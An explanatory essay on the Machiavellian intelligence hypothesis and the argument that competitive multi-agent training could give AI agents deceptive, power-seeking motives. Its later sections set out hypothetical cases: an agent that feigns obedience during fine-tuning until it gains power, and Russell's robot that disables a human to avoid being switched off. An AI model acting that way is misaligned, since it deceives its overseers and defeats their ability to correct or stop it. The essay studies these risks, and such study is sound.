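# The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis as an analogy for multi-agent AI training

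## What is the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, and what is multi-agent training?

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the claim that primates, including humans, evolved their intelligence largely because members of the same group competed with and manoeuvred against one another. It comes from the study of primates and got its name in 1988. Multi-agent training is the training of several AI programs in a shared setting, where the success of each depends on what the others do. Some AI researchers treat the hypothesis as a guide to what such training might produce. If living among rivals made primates clever and good at deceiving and manipulating one another, programs that learn among rivals might develop the same abilities.

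### From lemurs to Machiavelli

Until the 1980s, most scientists thought intelligence was an adaptation to the physical world, used for finding food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. In the human version of this view, "man the tool maker", complex societies were a by-product of technical skill. Byrne, who took part in this history, recounts it in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018). He cites as an early dissent a 1953 paper by Michael Chance and Allan Mead, who were struck by how male baboons manoeuvred around each other and suggested that social problems might select for intelligence in general.

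Alison Jolly reached a similar idea by studying lemurs, primates only distantly related to monkeys and apes. She began observing them at the Berenty Reserve in Madagascar in 1963, according to a tribute from the University of Turin. The lemurs lived in highly social groups but seemed inept with objects, which is hard to explain if technical intelligence has to develop before social life. In 1966 she proposed the opposite order, with general intelligence resulting from complex social living.

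Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the case at length in *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976). He asked why apes in the laboratory reason far better than their lives in the wild seem to require, given that natural selection trims abilities an animal does not need. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, and they did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but he argued that they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal, and that neither takes much reasoning.

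Humphrey's answer was other members of the group. Robinson Crusoe's island was a hard place to live, but Humphrey thought Man Friday's arrival "really made things difficult for Crusoe". Unlike a termite mound, a companion changes its tactics while someone studies it. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where a player has to plan through a branching tree of possible replies. Each member of a primate group gains from keeping the group intact and also from exploiting and outmanoeuvring the others. To do both, it must calculate from ambiguous evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions.

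The part of the essay most relevant to AI is a feedback loop. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population. If cleverness brings social success, and social success brings more surviving offspring, then any heritable trait that helps an animal outwit its fellows will spread. The average fellow then becomes harder to outwit, so animals must be cleverer still to succeed. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". The more common term is an arms race, in which each side's improvement puts pressure on the other to improve. He thought it would eventually stop, most likely when social "arguments" took more time to settle than the animals could spare.

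Humphrey proposed that the chief role of creative intellect was to hold society together. He compared social interaction to chess but thought the comparison failed in one respect. Unlike chess players, who only want to win, social animals temper their selfishness with what he called sympathy, a tendency to make a partner's goals partly their own.

The reference to Machiavelli comes from the primatologist Frans de Waal, whose *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) described the power struggles of a group of chimpanzees and used quotations from Machiavelli to explain the logic of their alliances. In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, of the University of St Andrews, used the name for an edited book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. It reprinted the papers by Chance and Mead, Jolly and Humphrey alongside newer work on alliances, social knowledge and deception. By the book's thirtieth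 anniversary, other works had cited it more than 3,000 times (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018, *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*).

Specialists do not credit Frans de Waal with the hypothesis, though popular accounts sometimes do. *Social learning, culture and the ‘socio-cultural brain’ of human and non-human primates* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2016) calls Humphrey the "key originator" and treats Jolly as a forerunner (the co-author is Erica van de Waal, not Frans de Waal). Humphrey added a postscript conceding that Jolly had anticipated him at several points. The fairest summary is probably that Jolly published the idea before Humphrey, Humphrey turned it into a theory with a mechanism, and Frans de Waal supplied the link to Machiavelli.

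### What the name covers

The name has caused confusion. Machiavelli advised his prince to be friendly, cooperative and generous for as long as that served him, and Byrne's use of the term includes this friendly behaviour. A monkey is Machiavellian in this sense when it grooms an unrelated companion and later gets that companion's help in a fight, when it makes friendly overtures to repair a valuable relationship after a quarrel, or when it answers an attack on its relative by attacking a low-ranking relative of the attacker. Whether the means are kind or nasty, the benefit is ultimately selfish, going to the animal or its kin.

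Psychologists also use "Machiavellianism" for a personality trait, which Richard Christie and Florence Geis described in 1970 as the ability to detach oneself from conventional morality and emotion in order to better deceive and manipulate people. The trait concerns differences between individuals, while the hypothesis concerns why whole lineages became intelligent. A population of warm, loyal coalition-builders could fit the hypothesis while scoring low on the trait. Hopper and colleagues attribute confusion between the two partly to the shared word and partly to the fame of Byrne and Whiten's early work on deception. Some researchers now say "social intelligence" instead. Byrne accepts that this avoids one misunderstanding but thinks it invites another, because it obscures the selfish benefit.

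The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is also distinct from the social brain hypothesis, the broader claim that the demands of group life, cooperative as well as competitive, explain large primate brains. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar introduced that label in the 1990s after comparing brain measurements with group sizes across primate species. Researchers disagree about how the two ideas relate. Whiten and van de Waal regard Dunbar's hypothesis as the neural version of the Machiavellian one. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, separate the two sharply. They describe the Machiavellian hypothesis as being about individuals competing to steal food and mates, with deception as its defining feature, and treat the social brain hypothesis as one of four other social explanations.

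Dunbar and Shultz define the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis more narrowly than Byrne and Whiten would accept, but a milder form of their distinction between it and the social brain hypothesis is worth keeping. On the Machiavellian hypothesis, an animal needs intelligence because its companions are also its rivals, and it forms alliances to get ahead of some of them. On the social brain hypothesis, it also needs intelligence to keep a close-knit group coordinated, even when no animal is trying to outwit another. Evidence for the social brain hypothesis is therefore not automatically evidence for the Machiavellian one.

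The hypothesis also has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest, which hardly anyone now disputes, is only that primates use their intelligence on social problems. One stronger version is that social life did more than the physical environment to raise intelligence in general. Another is that social life shaped specifically social abilities, such as working out what another animal knows or intends. Which of the two stronger versions is right matters for a comparison with AI, because a process that improved only social skills would be a poor way to produce general capability.

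### Tactical deception

Tactical deception, the kind of manoeuvring that worries people most about AI, is the use of a normally honest behaviour in a context where it misleads another individual to the deceiver's advantage. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) gives the example of a baboon fleeing an aggressive pursuer. It suddenly took up an alert posture and watched the horizon, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or a neighbouring group. Nothing was there, but the pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

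Two further conditions in the full definition explain why such cases are rare. The animal must use the deceptive version much less often than the honest one, and the victim must be a familiar individual. If a baboon tried the horizon trick on the same companions every day, they would soon ignore it and might also stop helping the baboon. Because each observer sees few cases, Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and assembled 75 candidate records.

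The definition doesn't require the baboon to understand that it is planting a false belief, and Byrne thinks most of the recorded cases need no such understanding. An animal with good social knowledge, able to learn a new tactic in a few trials, could pick this one up from a coincidence. Perhaps it once really did glance at something in mid-chase, and the chase ended. This explanation is relevant here because a large part of modern AI also works by learning from consequences, with or without understanding.

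### Learning from reward

Humphrey himself came close to describing multi-agent training, except that one of his participants was an animal rather than a program. In his postscript, he called for a laboratory test of social skill in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that its own behaviour kept changing. He added that the animal's partner need not be alive and might be a "social robot" controlled by a computer.

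Multi-agent training is based on reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. The learner, or agent, is a program that receives a description of its situation and responds with an action, which may be a move in a game or a sentence in a negotiation. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, which are a very large set of adjustable numbers. The designers assign rewards to outcomes, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and shape the agent's behaviour only through these rewards. After a batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more probable in similar situations, and the process repeats.

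An agent that learns alone in a fixed setting eventually runs out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates this with a solitary game on a board of 19 by 19 points, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing more to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

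That is the attraction of multi-agent training, in which an agent's reward depends on the behaviour of other agents, which may themselves be learning. Suppose one agent finds a good reply to a second agent's strategy. The second agent now does worse, so its updates push it towards a new strategy, which gives the first agent a new problem that no designer set. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, and they cite Humphrey's theory of human intelligence as an example. They also argue that cooperation can produce autocurricula, because a group has to solve the problem of acting together.

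The simplest way to supply an opponent is self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is then always about the right strength, and it can learn to exploit any weakness in the agent's play. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, reached the level of human experts this way, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later used self-play to master chess, shogi and Go.

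An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress, however, whereas Humphrey's ratchet turns in only one direction. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock switches to paper, the opponent responds with scissors, and the player returns to rock, so the challenges continue without getting harder. Agents in more complex games can fall into similar loops when they forget how to beat strategies that their opponents have abandoned, so designers usually keep a variety of older opponents in the training pool.

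### A small bargaining game

Most of the games in the last few paragraphs are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss. Most social life among primates isn't zero-sum, and neither is much of what people might want AI agents to do for them. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

For example, two agents, A and B, might exchange messages to divide a lamp and two identical books. The lamp is worth 6 points to A and 2 to B, while each book is worth 2 points to A and 4 to B. Neither agent knows the other's values. Each agent's reward is its own point total, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

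| Outcome | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the lamp, B takes both books | 6 | 8 |
| A takes the lamp and one book, B takes one book | 8 | 4 |
| A takes both books, B takes the lamp | 4 | 2 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both agents prefer any of these deals to none, and both prefer the first to the third, so they have a reason to tell each other what they value. But their interests conflict over the second book. A could start by claiming that it cares mainly about the books, then make a show of giving one up in return for the lamp. If B believes this and accepts, A earns 8 instead of 6, and the training algorithm makes the messages that led there more probable, whether or not they were true. But B is also learning, and each loss makes it a little less likely to accept that sort of offer, so A's trick may not last. Honest openings can also earn reward, and which habit A learns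 will depend on which opponents it meets and how often it meets them.

If each agent's reward is instead its own points minus the other's, the game becomes zero-sum. Any deal that puts one agent ahead then leaves the other worse off than walking away, and neither has reason to believe the other's messages. The structure of the reward therefore matters at least as much as competition in determining what agents learn to do to each other.

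The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis attributes certain human abilities to social competition. Should researchers expect agents trained against each other to develop the same abilities? If they do, will they also develop human-like motives, such as a readiness to deceive and a desire for power?

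## How does the argument from human evolution to AI run?

Some AI researchers think the answer to both questions may be yes. Their argument has five premises:

1. Competition within social groups raised human intelligence.
2. The same competition made people inclined to deceive, manipulate and seek power.
3. Multi-agent training puts a similar pressure on AI agents.
4. Motives that form under this pressure survive the later training that prepares an agent for its job.
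5. Training on limited tasks, such as answering questions, lacks this pressure.

If premises 1 and 3 are true, training agents against each other could make them highly capable. If premises 2 and 4 are also true, the resulting agents would be dangerous to the people who use them. Without premise 5, which compares ways of building AI, the argument would support a general worry about AI but give developers no reason to prefer one kind of training to another.

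The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closest to stating the whole argument, in two blog posts, *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Ngo doesn't number the premises this way or mention the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis by name. He presents the eight claims as ideas worth investigating and writes, "I don’t currently believe that all of them are true as stated". He calls it only "plausible" that competition made humans deceptive.

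### Rivals as a source of capability

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind have made the most detailed case that rivals could make AI more capable. They start from a practical difficulty they call the "problem problem". A lone agent needs a steady supply of new environments, and building them is slow, much like designing video games. They suggest that this difficulty did not arise in nature because each species' innovations change the conditions to which others must adapt. Their summary of Humphrey's theory mentions only manipulation in pursuit of rank and leaves out his point about holding society together.

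Leibo and colleagues extend the argument from animals to software with the term "adaptive unit", which covers a species evolving genetically, a reinforcement learning agent and a society whose culture is changing. They argue that many of the same principles apply whether a unit adapts by evolution or by learning, and premise 3 depends heavily on that claim.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) call the mechanism "Machiavellian selection" in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. An animal that understands its companions better can predict and control them better, and is harder for them to predict. Suppose two monkeys trade grooming for help in fights. Each would gain by accepting the grooming and skipping some of the fights. Once enough monkeys do this, remembering who failed to turn up becomes useful. A cheat then does best by skipping only the fights its partner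 won't hear about, so the partner benefits from finding other ways to hear about them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call this a cognitive arms race and say it might lead to runaway growth in intelligence.

They also explain why developers might want such a process. Large AI models learn from human writing, the supply of which may become a bottleneck. Agents that interact produce new data for each other. They also give each other opponents they can sometimes beat, whereas a beginner who played only a grandmaster would never earn a reward to learn from.

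Neither paper treats competition as sufficient, though. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that skilled agents in two-player zero-sum games tend to get stuck in rock-paper-scissors loops. When they wrote, multi-agent algorithms still failed to produce "compounding innovation", in which each invention builds on earlier ones. Leibo and colleagues think humans escaped such loops because their cultural memory is exceptionally long. They also describe a process in which human groups punished, and sometimes killed, their most aggressive members and so became more tolerant over many generations.

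This weakens the link between capability and danger. If imitation, language and shared rules account for much of human intelligence, then developers might get capable agents from training that gives little reward for deceit. The argument holds only if competition contributed so much to human intelligence that developers who train for similar intelligence are likely to get the bad motives too.

### From capability to danger

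In *Eight claims*, Ngo attributes human intelligence to both competition and cooperation. Competition supplied challenges of about the right difficulty, while cooperation made language useful and allowed knowledge to accumulate. His premise about intelligence is therefore closer to the social brain hypothesis than to the Machiavellian one. He attributes only deception, manipulation and the hunger for power to competition in particular.

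In his 2020 post, Ngo explains why designers would struggle to keep such traits out. He imagines agents in a virtual world that earn reward for gathering virtual food, which makes them rivals. To get more food, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The researchers want general skills rather than virtual food, but those skills are hard to reward directly, so they choose a simple goal that makes the agents compete and cooperate. As a result, the reward specifies very little of what the agents learn.

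The obvious fix is to add a second reward that penalises bad behaviour, but Ngo argues that bad behaviour may not be well defined in a simulation. If one agent tricks another out of virtual food, it is unclear whether the designers should punish the dishonesty or welcome the trick as a sign of growing skill. The tasks exist only to make the agents cleverer, and they may not resemble anything people would later ask the agents to do.

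*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, contains a narrower version of the argument. Evolution plausibly favoured aggression, vengefulness, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders in humans, and competitive training could favour the same traits in AI. The survey describes how this might happen when an agent can succeed only by outperforming the others, or when agents have directly opposed goals, such as control of the same scarce resource. Both situations are close to zero-sum. In the bargaining game over a lamp and two books, they correspond to the version in which each agent's reward is its own points minus the other's. The case for premise 3 is weaker where agents can also gain by agreeing.

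The survey also draws the biological comparison differently from Leibo and colleagues. It likens the gradual adjustment of one agent's weights to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which systems to use, copy or ban to evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases his prediction of deceptive, power-seeking AI on competition among corporations and militaries, which is separate from the argument about training.

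### The obedient chief executive

Power-seeking learned in a simulation would matter much less if a little further training could remove it. Ngo doubts that it could. He gives the example of an agent that ends up running a company. It first trains for a long time among rivals, where having more resources helps with whatever it is doing, so training repeatedly reinforces gathering resources until this becomes one of its core motives. Its developers then fine-tune it, giving it a much shorter round of training on the task they care about. They want a chief executive that doesn't hoard resources for itself.

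Fine-tuning rewards the agent for good conduct as chief executive, and the agent could arrive at good conduct in two ways. It could lose the goal of amassing resources, or it could keep the goal and conclude that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. The developers would see good conduct in both cases, so if they reward only what they see, they would reward both equally.

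Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely because it "only requires one additional inference". The agent already has the goal and just has to notice that obedience now serves that goal. Losing the goal would require undoing what training had reinforced throughout the long first phase. He compares this with humans, who can learn modern jobs in only a few years and still have their basic biological drives while doing them. He expects the problem to be worst for motives that were useful in almost every situation during training, such as gathering resources and building coalitions.

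This is an argument about which change is simpler, and Ngo offers no experiment to support it. It assumes that the agent has a goal beyond its current task and can plan for a time when its developers have less control. An agent that only had a habit of picking up nearby food would have no long-term goal to protect, and further training might replace the habit. Ngo was unsure whether it was useful to speak of "motivations" in GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that he thought came closest at the time to what he was describing.

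As a remedy, he proposes that humans start instructing the agents earlier, during the long first phase, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already seek, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded.

One commenter replied that Ngo's own reasoning counts against this. If the agents learn to preserve themselves and acquire resources before they learn to follow instructions, they may learn to follow instructions only as a means to those ends, which also takes just one more inference. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but answered that timing might matter. Fine-tuning a chief executive is like starting on a new task 99% of the way through training, whereas obedience training might start 20% of the way through, when other motives have had less time to settle.

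Another commenter thought rivalry between agents would interfere with what they learn. In a population that obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can benefit if it imitates it by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others then learn to distrust any instruction that isn't in the exact format they are used to from humans. They would have learned to recognise a format, but not necessarily to do what people want.

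### Is answering questions any safer?

Ngo supports premise 5 only briefly, saying in *Eight claims* that it seems plausible that AGIs trained to answer questions, or to do other tasks of limited scope, would be safer and less goal-directed. The main challenge in the comments was that living in groups gave humans reasons to tell the truth as well as a talent for lying, so multi-agent training might produce either honesty or deception. The commenter wasn't sure that a system rewarded by human judges for its answers would be any less deceptive.

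A second commenter argued that honesty evolved because groups benefit when members can make binding commitments or when lying hurts the liar. A single agent learning among humans who don't adapt to it would face no such pressure. On this view, training among other agents offers at least some hope of honesty, which reverses Ngo's ranking. The same commenter still expected deception to win by default, both against humans and between AIs. The exchange also raised the possibility that AIs would learn to be honest with each other but not with people. Premise 5 is doubtful however honesty evolved, because a system rewarded for satisfying a human judge can sometimes earn that reward by fooling the judge, even without a rival.

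Training data raises another problem for premise 5. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that models trained on human text and feedback can pick up human biases, and it lists vengefulness among the human tendencies that could worsen conflict. A question-answering model trained without competitors may still have learned from a great deal of writing by people who competed with each other. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo also allows that a complex environment could challenge a single agent much as other agents would. The contrast he needs may therefore be between broad and narrow training, regardless of the number of agents.

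### The reply that AI never evolved

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador start from a similar view of human evolution and reach the opposite conclusion. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They find the confusion understandable because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. But they argue that intelligence only helps an animal pursue its goals and doesn't supply them, any more than horns do. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

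Part of the evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate.

These cases show that intelligence and the desire to dominate do not always occur together. They also suggest that competition produces the desire to dominate, since male and female elephants belong to one species, and the sex that has to compete for mates is the one that fights for rank. If so, it matters a great deal whether AI agents compete during training. LeCun and Zador's reassurance depends on AI having skipped the process that made primates domineering. That may be true of a program trained to label photographs, but it is much less clearly true of agents that have spent most of their training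 in a simulated society, outmanoeuvring rivals for food and allies.

LeCun and Zador therefore accept something close to premise 2 and apply premise 5 to AI in general. They disagree with Ngo mostly over premise 3, and how much they disagree depends on which training methods developers use.

### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is a different argument that also predicts power-seeking AI, but it doesn't depend on evolutionary history. The idea is that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to seek them. In a Facebook discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, this was the main objection to LeCun and Zador's article.

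The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simple example. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the agent has a button that disables the human. Suppose fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, and *p* is the chance that the human switches the agent off first. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it can press the button without a penalty. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even if nobody built a survival instinct or a love of power into the agent.

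LeCun replied that only foolish designers would leave out a safeguard. In the example, that could be a penalty *c* for pressing the button, which lowers the expected reward from pressing to 1 − *c*. The agent then doesn't press the button if *c* is larger than *p*. A penalty of 0.05 is enough when the risk of being switched off is 1%, but not when it is 20%. A penalty above 1 would always be enough for this button, but it wouldn't stop the agent from disabling the human in other ways the designers hadn't thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective.

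LeCun thought designers could correct an objective when problems appeared, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought the Facebook example showed that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Zador added that attacking humans would rarely be the best plan because it invites retaliation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the central disagreement was over whether people can make an AI's objectives match their own values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not.

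In a footnote, Ngo distinguishes his argument from instrumental convergence, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Instrumental convergence applies to an agent that already has goals, while Ngo's argument is about how training gives an agent its goals. In Russell's example, power is useful to the robot only until the coffee arrives, and LeCun said you can turn the robot off after that. The chief executive in Ngo's example wants resources whether or not the job requires them.

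LeCun also claimed in the debate that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he argued, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. If he is right, competitive training looks worse, because it could turn a weak and temporary reason to seek power into a lasting drive.

Ngo's example combines the two arguments. The executive's wish for resources comes from competitive training, but its feigned obedience is a means to an end, so premise 4 relies on the kind of instrumental reasoning Russell described. An AI that seeks power is weak evidence for the evolutionary argument, since instrumental convergence predicts the same behaviour in any sufficiently capable agent with a goal. Better evidence would come from comparing equally capable agents, some trained against rivals and some not, and finding that the first group sought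 power even when power didn't help with the task.

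## Did competition within groups make primates and humans intelligent?

Premise 1, that competition within social groups raised human intelligence, requires both that this was possible and that it happened. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so outwitting rivals would have had to produce enough extra offspring to make up for this energy use. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) used a computer model to test whether that was possible. Studies of living species and fossils test whether it happened, and their results are less favourable to the premise.

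### A runaway in a model population

Gavrilets and Vose simulated groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males compete for mates. Genes control a male's learning ability, which determines how fast he picks up a strategy, and his cerebral capacity, which determines how many strategies his brain can hold. Males occasionally invent strategies, learn them from one another and sometimes forget them, but don't inherit them genetically. Gavrilets and Vose call these strategies memes. Each one gives a fixed advantage in contests and has a fixed difficulty, and the more useful ones tend to be harder to learn.

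A male's score is the total advantage of all the strategies he knows. If his score exceeds his rival's by *d*, his chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/2)). That is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when he leads by 2. A strategy that both males know cancels out of the difference, so it no longer helps anyone win once every male has learned it.

Contests then determine who fathers the next generation. In the standard runs, a male who wins every contest can expect ten times as many offspring as one who wins half, and a male who wins three-quarters can expect nearly four times as many. But both brain traits reduce a child's chance of surviving to adulthood, from 100% with neither trait to 78% with the highest possible values of both.

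The population starts with both traits at zero, and for thousands of generations very little changes. A brain needs both the ability to learn strategies and the capacity to hold them, so a mutation that raises only one trait has drawbacks and no benefit. The runaway phase begins when one trait drifts above zero by chance and stays there long enough for a mutation to raise the other. Males with both traits must also survive long enough to learn something from their companions. From then on, any further increase lets a male learn more strategies and father more offspring. The number of strategies in circulation also rises, which gives good learners more to learn.

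With realistic settings, this "cognitive explosion" takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations to begin, and substantial abilities then evolve within another 5,000 to 10,000. Gavrilets and Vose estimate the overall time scale at 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. The process eventually stops because larger brains reduce the chance of survival. In the simulations, capacity reaches the maximum the model allows, while learning ability levels off when the extra matings from learning slightly faster no longer make up for the lower chance of survival.

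In one set of simulations by Gavrilets and Vose, stronger competition made populations modestly cleverer. When they raised the number of females available to a male who wins every contest from 5 to 20, average learning ability rose from 0.30 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and average capacity rose from 47.5 to 57 out of a possible 64.

The model produces a ratchet that differs somewhat from the one Humphrey described. He expected each generation to need more ingenious plans than the last. In the model, males come to know more strategies, but the strategies become simpler because simple ones spread faster from one male to the next. Males also can't learn to counter a particular strategy, since its advantage never changes after a male invents it.

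Little in Gavrilets and Vose's model requires the strategies to be manipulative. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* that the model really describes cultural evolution, in which brains grow because there is more and more to learn from other people. Gavrilets and Vose assumed that individuals who win contests have more offspring, and they warn against applying the model directly to human history. They showed that social competition could have enlarged the brain fairly quickly, but they did not compare it with other possible causes.

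### When does it pay to remember?

The males in that model only compete, but real primates also exchange favours, which Byrne counts as Machiavellian when the benefit is ultimately selfish. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, therefore studied a setting in which individuals can gain from cooperating as well as from cheating. They evolved small neural networks that played one of two games over many rounds, with both players choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect.

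| A player's choice | Opponent's choice | Points in the prisoner's dilemma | Points in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 7 | 8 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are both mixed-motive games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating goes entirely to the other player, as when one animal gives food to another. A player who expects to meet its opponent only once does better by defecting, whatever the opponent does. In the snowdrift game, the players share the benefit, as in a joint hunt, so a player whose opponent defects does better by cooperating than by defecting too.

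Each network received its own points and its opponent's points from the previous round, and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between these inputs and the output, it could have up to ten nodes for computation and up to ten for memory. A network with none of these nodes repeated its inherited first move forever. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes and penalized networks for having more, so larger networks could spread only if they scored enough extra points to offset the penalty. In every generation, each of 50 networks played all the others, and those with higher scores tended to leave more offspring. Mutations added nodes, removed them and changed the connections. Each game had ten runs of 50,000 generations.

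A simplified example shows why memory helps only at some times. Suppose a match of the prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds, and some players use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat earns 19 points against a player who always defects, while two constant defectors earn 20 each, so memory doesn't help in a population of defectors. But two tit-for-tat players earn 60 each, and a defector earns only 25 against tit-for-tat. Once more than about 3% of the population plays tit-for-tat, it does better than defecting, ignoring the penalty for the extra nodes.

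Memory becomes a disadvantage again when nearly everyone cooperates, because a player who cooperates blindly also earns 60 points from each match and avoids the penalty for nodes. Blind cooperators spread, and then defectors return because they can earn 70 points from each blind cooperator.

The simulated populations went through similar cycles. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising from, or was just above, the level at which one-off games would settle. That level was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 23% in the snowdrift game. Networks gained most from telling cooperators and cheats apart at these times.

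Larger networks also made more elaborate cheating possible, such as cooperating at first and then switching to defection. McNally and colleagues found an arms race in which complex strategies selected for other complex strategies that could outwit them. In the prisoner's dilemma, ungenerous strategies that responded to the opponent's behaviour drove the arms race while cooperation was rare, and more cooperative ones such as tit-for-tat drove it as cooperation spread. As networks grew, cooperation became less frequent on average in the prisoner's dilemma and rose only negligibly in the snowdrift game.

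These results support a Machiavellian arms race in Byrne's broad sense, but not the idea that conflict alone makes animals clever. Without some prospect of cooperation, the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect every time, which takes little intelligence. McNally and colleagues also suggest that high relatedness, meaning that group members are much more likely than chance to share genes, could limit the evolution of intelligence. Close relatives may evolve to help each other unconditionally, which requires no memory of who has cheated.

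The study is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because its networks faced only one kind of decision and the simulations didn't test whether the extra nodes would help with any other task. McNally and colleagues conjecture that intelligence evolved for trading favours could make further social behaviour possible, such as choosing partners or punishing cheats, and so keep the arms race going. The AI argument depends on this conjecture, or something like it, being true.

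### Group size or diet?

The best-known evidence that social life enlarged primate brains is a correlation Dunbar published in 1992. He compared primates by their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Primates with higher ratios tended to live in larger groups. Dunbar and Shultz describe the relationship between brain size and group size as remarkably robust in primates, but say it doesn't hold in other mammals or birds.

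Even a perfect correlation of this kind wouldn't settle whether premise 1 is true. A larger group contains more allies as well as more rivals, so the correlation would fit both the Machiavellian hypothesis and the social brain hypothesis. It would also be unclear whether large groups select for large brains, or whether animals that evolved large brains for some other reason might find it easier to live in large groups.

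In 2017, two reanalyses questioned whether group size mattered at all. DeCasien, Williams and Higham stated their conclusion in their title, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Powell, Isler and Barton also found that ecology predicted brain size better. A common explanation for a link with diet is that the location and timing of fruit are less predictable than those of leaves, so an animal that lives on fruit may need a better memory and better planning.

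Dunbar and Shultz, in the same year, gave diet a different role. They cite analyses across mammals that found no relationship between fruit-eating and brain size after controlling for group size. They think better foraging helps an animal get the energy to support a large brain, but that the animal needs the brain for some other reason. They also point out that most primate species show no inventive foraging and a few show a great deal, so inventive foraging can't easily explain the gradual differences in brain size across primates.

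Later studies have mostly found a role for both diet and sociality. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, with some support for sociality. Among carnivores, the most notable predictor was home range size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) also found a role for both factors in primates, in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*.

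Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. They found that social life was consistently associated with the absolute size of the brain and with measures of the neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. They also used a statistical method for tracing likely causes and found that the neocortex predicted group size. That fits the idea that a large neocortex makes life in large groups possible, but it doesn't explain why the neocortex grew.

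The answer may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* tested 11 variables, including daily travel distance as a proxy for the difficulty of foraging and population density as a proxy for that of social life. Travel distance had a clear effect on the whole brain, while density had a much weaker one. In the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, the two effects were about equal. In another prefrontal region, the effect of density was not statistically significant.

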